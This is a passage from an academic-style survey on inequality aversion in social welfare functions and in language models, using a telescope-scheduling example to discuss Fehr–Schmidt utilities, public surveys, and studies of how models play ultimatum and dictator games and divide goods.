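Levelling down the utilities that go into a power mean never raises it. If $p$ is positive and one person's utility falls while nobody else's changes, the sum falls and so does $M$. If $p$ is negative, the sum rises, but the exponent $1/p$ is also negative, so $M$ still falls. In the extreme case where only the lowest utility counts, $M$ either falls or stays the same.

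Whether this protects Ana depends on what the designer enters as utility. With equal weights, an idle telescope scores 10 at every value of $p$. The table shows the score if Ana gets the spare hours. Its second column uses the average α and β.

| $p$ | Hours as utilities (20 and 10) | Fehr–Schmidt utilities (16.69 and 5.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| 0 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| −1 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
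| Minus infinity | 10.0 | 5.3 |

When utility is measured in hours, no value of $p$ favors leaving the telescope idle. With Fehr–Schmidt utilities, the system leaves it idle if $p$ is below about 0.36. Measured in those utilities, this isn't levelling down, because Tom's utility rises from 5.33 to 10 when Ana loses the hours.

The choice between hours and Fehr–Schmidt utilities also affects what a system would learn from an observatory director's decisions. Suppose the director cares a great deal about whoever has least, but considers envy irrelevant and gives Ana the hours. A learner that used Fehr–Schmidt utilities would infer a $p$ above 0.36 and could conclude that the director cares little about people who are badly off. If another director left the telescope idle, the same learner would explain the decision with a low $p$, but a learner that used hours would have to treat it as an error,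 since no $p$ explains it.

Fehr–Schmidt utilities can also be zero or negative, which the method doesn't allow. Tom's utility when Ana has the hours is 10 − 10α, which isn't positive if α is 1 or more, as it is for 40 percent of Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population. Adding a large enough constant to everyone's utility would make the utilities positive, but would also change the decisions at any $p$ other than 1. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists the welfare functions that satisfy a standard set of axioms under different assumptions about how people's utilities compare. Any $p$ between the extremes, other than 1, requires utilities with meaningful ratios, and therefore a meaningful zero.

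### The public's judgments

*What is the public's social welfare function?* reports an August 2025 survey in which a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults rated how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels. The researchers fixed the importance of going from 2 to 3 at 100, and the median rating for going from 9 to 10 was 49. The estimated η, the planner's inequality aversion, was 0.48, which makes social welfare roughly the sum of the square roots of people's satisfaction. With equal weights, $p$ is 1 − η, or 0.52.

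If a scheduler applied that value to the Fehr–Schmidt utilities, Ana would get the hours by a score of 10.25 to 10. This is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to the estimate of η. Respondents who said the questions made no sense at all had an η of about −0.10. Those who gave the second-highest rating for clarity had an η of 0.68, which would leave the telescope idle.

How people are asked matters even more. In a study by Cooper and colleagues, 300 UK adults chose between gambles over life satisfaction. Their choices implied that raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth about 2 to 13 percent as much as raising someone from 2 to 4. The same figure from the 2025 ratings is over 50 percent.

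The respondents judged as spectators, so α couldn't affect their answers directly. But they may not have been entirely detached, since happier people showed less aversion to inequality. Envy can also enter through the scores they were judging. If Tom rates his life a 4 because Ana has more telescope time, a planner with this welfare function gives him the same priority as someone who is ill and also rates theirs a 4.

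### Choosing between votes and judgments

Votes have some advantages over impartial judgments. The players in Democratic AI had played under both rules and had money at stake, while many survey respondents struggled to understand the task. The players also voted on entire rules. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that questions about one case at a time can miss what people want from a rule as a whole. A director who wants everyone to have similar hours over a year can't say who should get tonight's hours without knowing the rest of the schedule. A learner that processes each answer separately may miss this concern for equality or treat it as inconsistency.

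But a single vote contains very little information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that an even split could come from people who don't care or from two camps with strong opposing preferences. A planner concerned about inequality would want to know which. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies voters whose utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. In its model, one comparison per voter is enough to find the option with the highest total welfare but not to take inequality into account. Two comparisons per voter are enough for both, and so is one comparison in which voters also indicate how strongly they prefer an option.

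Knowing who gave each answer also helps. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) imagine a population in which half the people value options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled comparisons all three options look equally good, so a learner might pick A and leave half the people with nothing. If it learns each group's values separately and then maximizes the product or the minimum of the two groups' values, it chooses B.

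Zhong and colleagues leave it to others to decide which preferences are admissible. Their approach at least makes that decision possible, because a designer with a separate utility function for Tom can examine his α before combining his utility with anyone else's, which can't be done with only the totals from an election. For the telescope, the observatory could learn from the astronomers how useful extra hours are to each of them, and ask people with no stake how to weigh one astronomer's gain against another's. It would still have to decide whether to count Tom's unhappiness at being behind when measuring how useful the hours are to him.

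More recent work on Democratic AI has reduced the role of researchers without changing what the votes measure. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs no human-designed rivals. It starts with a random rule, has people vote between two runs of it, trains simulated players on the results, and uses those players to improve the rule. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong human-designed ones. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behavior will train the system may try to influence the result, much as Tom might exaggerate his envy to change the schedule.

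## Inequality aversion in language models

An observatory could also skip the votes and ask a language model to draw up the schedule. Developers train these models on large amounts of human-written text, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Either the text or the ratings could pass on a dislike of getting less than others. To test for this, researchers have had models play the same games as people and fitted the same formulas to their choices. The fitted α summarizes those choices and doesn't imply that a model minds anything.

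### The lowest offer a model accepts

*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to models' play in 56 versions of the ultimatum game and found a lower α and a higher β than in people. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found something similar for Google's Gemma-7B. They had it divide sums from 2 to 10 in whole units, repeated each game 100 times, and estimated an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542. They call this α low because they take 0.6 to 1.0 as typical of people, but it is almost the same as Nunnari and Pozzi's average of 0.467.

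Gemma's α of 0.454 may not measure a dislike of being behind, because Gemma accepted practically any positive offer, and the smallest was one unit. Under the usual conversion, someone who accepts one unit out of ten, but not zero, gets an α of 0.125, and someone who accepts one out of three, but not zero, gets an α of 1. A program that only maximized its own money would get an average α of 0.34 over sums from 3 to 10. Much of the 0.454 could therefore come from the size of the smallest unit.

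Araujo and Uhlig (*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, 2026) avoided this problem by asking six models to name the lowest share they would accept. The sums ranged from 10 to 10,000 dollars. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others a person asked it for "the lowest share of the amount that I should accept". The opponent was either a person or another AI. The last column of the table gives the α implied by each model's average lowest share.

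| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |

The models differ widely, and the averages hide much variation within each one. Llama 3.2 3B generally accepted only offers of at least half, a threshold no value of α can produce, but it accepted much less when it played for itself against another AI. When Llama 3.3 70B played under those conditions, the lowest share it would accept rose from about 2 percent of $10 to about 53 percent of $10,000, according to Araujo and Uhlig's regression. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts the same share at every stake.

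The offers of more than half are even harder to fit. The proposer gives up money and ends up with less than the responder, although under the formula no responder with β below 1 would have refused an equal split. The formula therefore allows such offers only if the proposer's α is below −0.5. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B have a high positive α as responders but, on average, would need a strongly negative one as proposers.

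The models mostly explained their generous offers by citing the risk of rejection. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep one dollar and give nine to an AI so that the AI would accept. Araujo and Uhlig warn that these explanations may not describe how a model arrived at its offer. They suspect that training models to be helpful assistants has made some of them too generous, though they didn't test this by comparing models before and after that training.

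### Equal splits in the dictator game

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave the dictator game to ten open-weight models. Most tended to give away about half, but Gemma 3 gave nothing every time. Cook and colleagues fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula and concluded that nearly all the models they could fit show stronger inequality aversion than people do.

Their table is easy to misread because it gives the logarithms of the parameters and uses α for being ahead and β for being behind, the reverse of Fehr and Schmidt's usage. Converted to Fehr and Schmidt's parameters, Microsoft's Phi 4 has a β of 1.48 and an α of 1.82. Taken literally, that β means Phi 4 would throw away money to reduce its lead.

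The α is also less informative than it looks. Suppose a dictator gives away a share $s$ and follows the logistic model of choice. The logarithm of the probability of choosing $s$ then changes with $s$ at a rate of

$$\lambda(2\beta-1)\ \text{ when } s<\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad -\lambda(1+2\alpha)\ \text{ when } s>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The choices determine only these two slopes, which depend on three unknowns, α, β and λ. Phi 4's choices would be exactly as probable if its α were zero, its β were 0.71 and its λ were 4.6 times as large. In the data, Phi 4 usually splits the money about equally and seldom gives away more than half, but a player that simply prefers more money to less would also seldom give away more than half.

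The results also changed with the wording. Llama 4 Scout gave away about 1 percent when asked to advise the dictator and about 45 percent when asked to act as the dictator. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game, for example as a currency exchange, the models shifted towards keeping the money.

Some of the equal splits may come from descriptions of experiments in the training data. Phi 4's explanation for giving away 40 percent was partly that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That finding comes from the ultimatum game and is irrelevant in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the split.

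In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with people who had played the same 18 games. These were versions of the ultimatum game, a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, in which one player can invest money with another who may keep it all. They estimated an α of 0.035 and a β of 0.61 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for the people. GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, so these estimates may reflect a habit of cooperating more than a trade-off between money and equality. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, mostly chose whatever earned them the most. Their behavior resembles GPT-5 mini's in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, so a designer can't assume that a newer model has the same parameters as an older one.

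### Dividing goods among other people

A model that draws up a schedule for Ana and Tom has no hours of its own, so its α as a player is weak evidence of how it would divide theirs. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested four models in a role closer to the scheduler's. They asked each model 100 times for the fairest solution to each of ten division problems that an earlier study had given to people.

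Two notions of fairness matter here. A division is equitable if everyone gets the same value from what they receive, or as near to it as possible. It is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. In one problem, three people must share three goods and five units of money. The table shows what each good is worth to each person.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
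| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose person 1 gets good 1, person 2 gets good 2 and person 3 gets good 3. If person 2 also gets the money, each person's share is worth 45 to them, so the division is equitable. But it isn't envy-free, because person 3 would rather have good 1, which is worth 50 to them. If person 3 gets the money instead, the shares are worth 45, 40 and 50 to their owners. This division is envy-free because nobody prefers another person's share, even though person 2 has the least.

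In the earlier study, 55.1 percent of people proposed the equitable division and 12.7 percent the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equitable division in 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. In another problem, 32.6 percent of people chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o produced that division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

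Envy-freeness depends on how Tom values Ana's bundle, so it has little to do with the envy that α measures, which is how much he minds that she has more. If Ana gets the ten spare hours, her schedule contains twenty hours, but Tom couldn't use ten of them. Assuming that their ordinary hours are equally useful, her schedule is therefore worth no more to him than his own. Giving her the hours is envy-free, although an equitable scheduler would leave the telescope idle instead. The Fehr–Schmidt formula still subtracts 4.67 from Tom's utility at the average α.

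In most of these problems, people weren't dividing anything for themselves, so their preference for equal values can't come from α. A scheduler that learned from them might waste the hours even with no information about Tom's feelings. The four models would be less likely to waste the hours for the sake of equality, but in two of the problems all four, like many people, left a good of little value to anyone unallocated when giving it to someone would have caused envy.

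When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 percent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama hardly ever did. The models' explanations suggest that the menu mattered because, when dividing goods themselves, they typically gave each item to someone who valued it highly, which seldom leads to equal values, and made errors in comparing numbers. GPT-4o and Claude seem to recognize an equal division more easily than they can construct one, so the unequal divisions they construct don't show that they prefer inequality. An observatory could get a less equal result by asking GPT-4o to write a schedule than by asking it to choose between schedules.

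Models can also level down as bystanders. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a model observed one player divide 30 dollars with another. It could spend part of its own 10 dollars to wipe out the divider's earnings, without giving them to anyone else. Of the five models, DeepSeek-v3 punished unequal divisions most, and Qwen-2.5 rarely punished them. As in the experiments on people, this behavior could reflect either punishment for greed or aversion to inequality.

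### From one task to another

Anyone who takes an α estimated in a test and uses it elsewhere assumes that the same α applies there. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tests that assumption on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. It estimates each model's preferences from fifteen choice tasks (ten established and five new), and again from three games played against a scripted partner. The games are a public goods game, a game in which players must contribute enough to avert a likely loss, and one in which they draw on a shared resource. The prompts disclosed the partner's strategy to the models.

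Leaving out a term for environmental effects, the utility function was

$$U = m\,[(1-a)\,X + a\,Y] - q\,|X-Y|$$

where $X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ is the partner's, $m$ is the weight on money, $a$ is the partner's share of that weight and $q$ is the dislike of a gap in either direction. (Abels and colleagues use other symbols.)

All three models had an $a$ of about one half in the choice tasks and close to zero in the games. Without special instructions, $q$ was near zero in both. Because $q$ treats being ahead and being behind alike, it can't separate α from β, but the weights on the two payoffs can be converted to α and β. Equal weights correspond to a β of 0.5 and an α of −0.5, because the model gives the partner's gains as much weight as its own even when the partner is ahead. An $a$ of zero corresponds to an α and a β of zero, because the partner's payoff has no weight.

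Abels and colleagues used the preferences from the choice tasks to predict the last round of each game, where planning ahead no longer matters. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. But estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. When models were told what to value, these predictions were generally at least as accurate as assuming that the model would follow its instructions perfectly.

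A scheduler's designer should therefore estimate α from decisions like those the scheduler will make, then check it against decisions not used in the estimate. An α estimated from a list of payoffs may even have the wrong sign. Success in these games is also limited evidence of success at a real observatory, because each game lasted at most five rounds and Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each.

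Instructions can change the estimates far more than the choice of task does. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about reducing inequality, the estimated weight on the gap averaged 0.98 out of 1 across the games. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gave models similar instructions in Charness and Rabin's dictator games, and they mostly chose the option with the smallest gap. In one game, the models could give the other person 800 and themselves 200, or leave both with nothing. DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B chose the unequal split, but the other models chose nothing for both. This is worrying for the telescope, because a sentence in the prompt asking for equal treatment might be enough to leave it idle.

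### Training a preference in

A designer who doesn't want to depend on instructions can try to train the preference into the model. Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to be self-interested, but it kept cooperating at high rates. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on 400 examples that they made by computing the best choices for a player with a given utility function.

All the examples were prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. In one, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. Lu and colleagues assumed that 28 percent of opponents return a first player's cooperation, which is what people in an earlier experiment expected on average. On that assumption, cooperating first earns 47.16 on average, compared with 43.72 for defecting, so a player who cares only about money should cooperate.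 The training text included both this calculation and the answer.

This example also gives information about α. A first player who cooperates has a 72 percent chance of ending up 56 behind, so a player who minds being behind but not being ahead would defect if their α were above 0.085. Lu and colleagues selected four fifths of the examples so that the intended type of player would choose differently from other types.

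One version was fine-tuned on examples with α, β and κ all set to zero, and another on examples with a κ of 0.5. The parameter κ measures moral concern, as in Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model. The table shows the estimates after fine-tuning and how often each version accepted an unequal offer in the ultimatum game. The last column covers offers of 15 out of 100.

| Version | α | β | Accepted, all offers | Accepted, 85/15 |
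|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.61 | 92% | 54% |
| Trained with κ = 0 | −0.030 | 0.22 | 56% | 0% |
| Trained with κ = 0.5 | −0.008 | 0.44 | 49% | 2% |

Both fine-tuned versions almost always refused 15, even though a rejection in this version of the game left each player with 10. A player with an α of zero should have accepted every time, so the training worked less well than α alone suggests. The single α covers all three games, and the version trained to be selfish always cooperated when it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, where it risked falling behind. That cooperation lowers the estimate and probably hides the refusals. Lu and colleagues suggest that this version learned to cooperate first because so many examples rewarded doing so, including examples meant to distinguish it from players who dislike being behind.

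To remove only the dislike of being behind, a designer would need to compute the example choices with α at zero and β at whatever value the system should keep. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor source of examples. The second player's choice never depends on whether α is zero or positive, because anyone who faces a defector earns more by defecting too. The examples should include low ultimatum offers and chances to pay various amounts to help or harm someone who is ahead. The designer would then need to estimate α separately in each game, including games the model hadn't trained on, so that opposite errors in different games don't cancel out.

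Even if this all worked, it would change only how the model acts when it has a payoff of its own. A scheduler would also need examples in which it divides hours between other people and the right answers come from an objective that ignores Tom's α. Without such examples, it might accept any offer as a player and still leave the telescope idle for Tom's sake.

Another approach is to change the model's internal activity directly. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B's activity when it was prompted to be generous with its activity when it was prompted to be selfish. Without either instruction, the model gave away 46.4 percent in the dictator game. Pushing its activity in the generous direction increased both its giving and the lowest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game, and pushing it the other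 way reduced both. Using this method to make a model demand less for itself could therefore also make it less generous. The two traits are only weakly related in people, so a designer can't rely on human data to predict this side effect.

### A model acting for someone else

Tom might not want his own agent to have an α of zero. Suppose it negotiates with Ana's agent over hours that both astronomers could use, and neither gets any unless the agents agree. With an α of 0.467, Tom's agent would refuse any offer below about 24 percent of the hours. With an α of zero, it would accept almost any offer, however small, so an opponent who knew this could take nearly all the hours. GPT-5 mini's answers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment are close to those of an agent with an α of zero.

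Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied what people consider appropriate for a model in this position. They asked 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to rate every possible decision in a game over ten units of money. Participants earned a bonus if they guessed the most common rating, so the ratings reflect what participants thought others approve of, which may differ from their own views.

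In the dictator game, participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice, whether it was made by a person or by a model acting for that person. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when a model made them. The drop was larger for splits that favored the dictator. People seem to expect the same division from a model as from a person, but to be somewhat less comfortable with a model deciding it.

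Participants were more accepting of refusals. In the ultimatum game, they rated a model's rejection of a person's offer about as appropriate as a rejection by the person the model represented. They also found it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's, but only when the offer was more than half of the total. For low offers there was no clear difference.

Tom's model could therefore probably turn down a low offer without seeming to overstep, which is an argument for letting it use his α when it bargains for him. But the observatory's scheduler also represents Ana, and when only she can use the hours, refusing on Tom's behalf gets him nothing.
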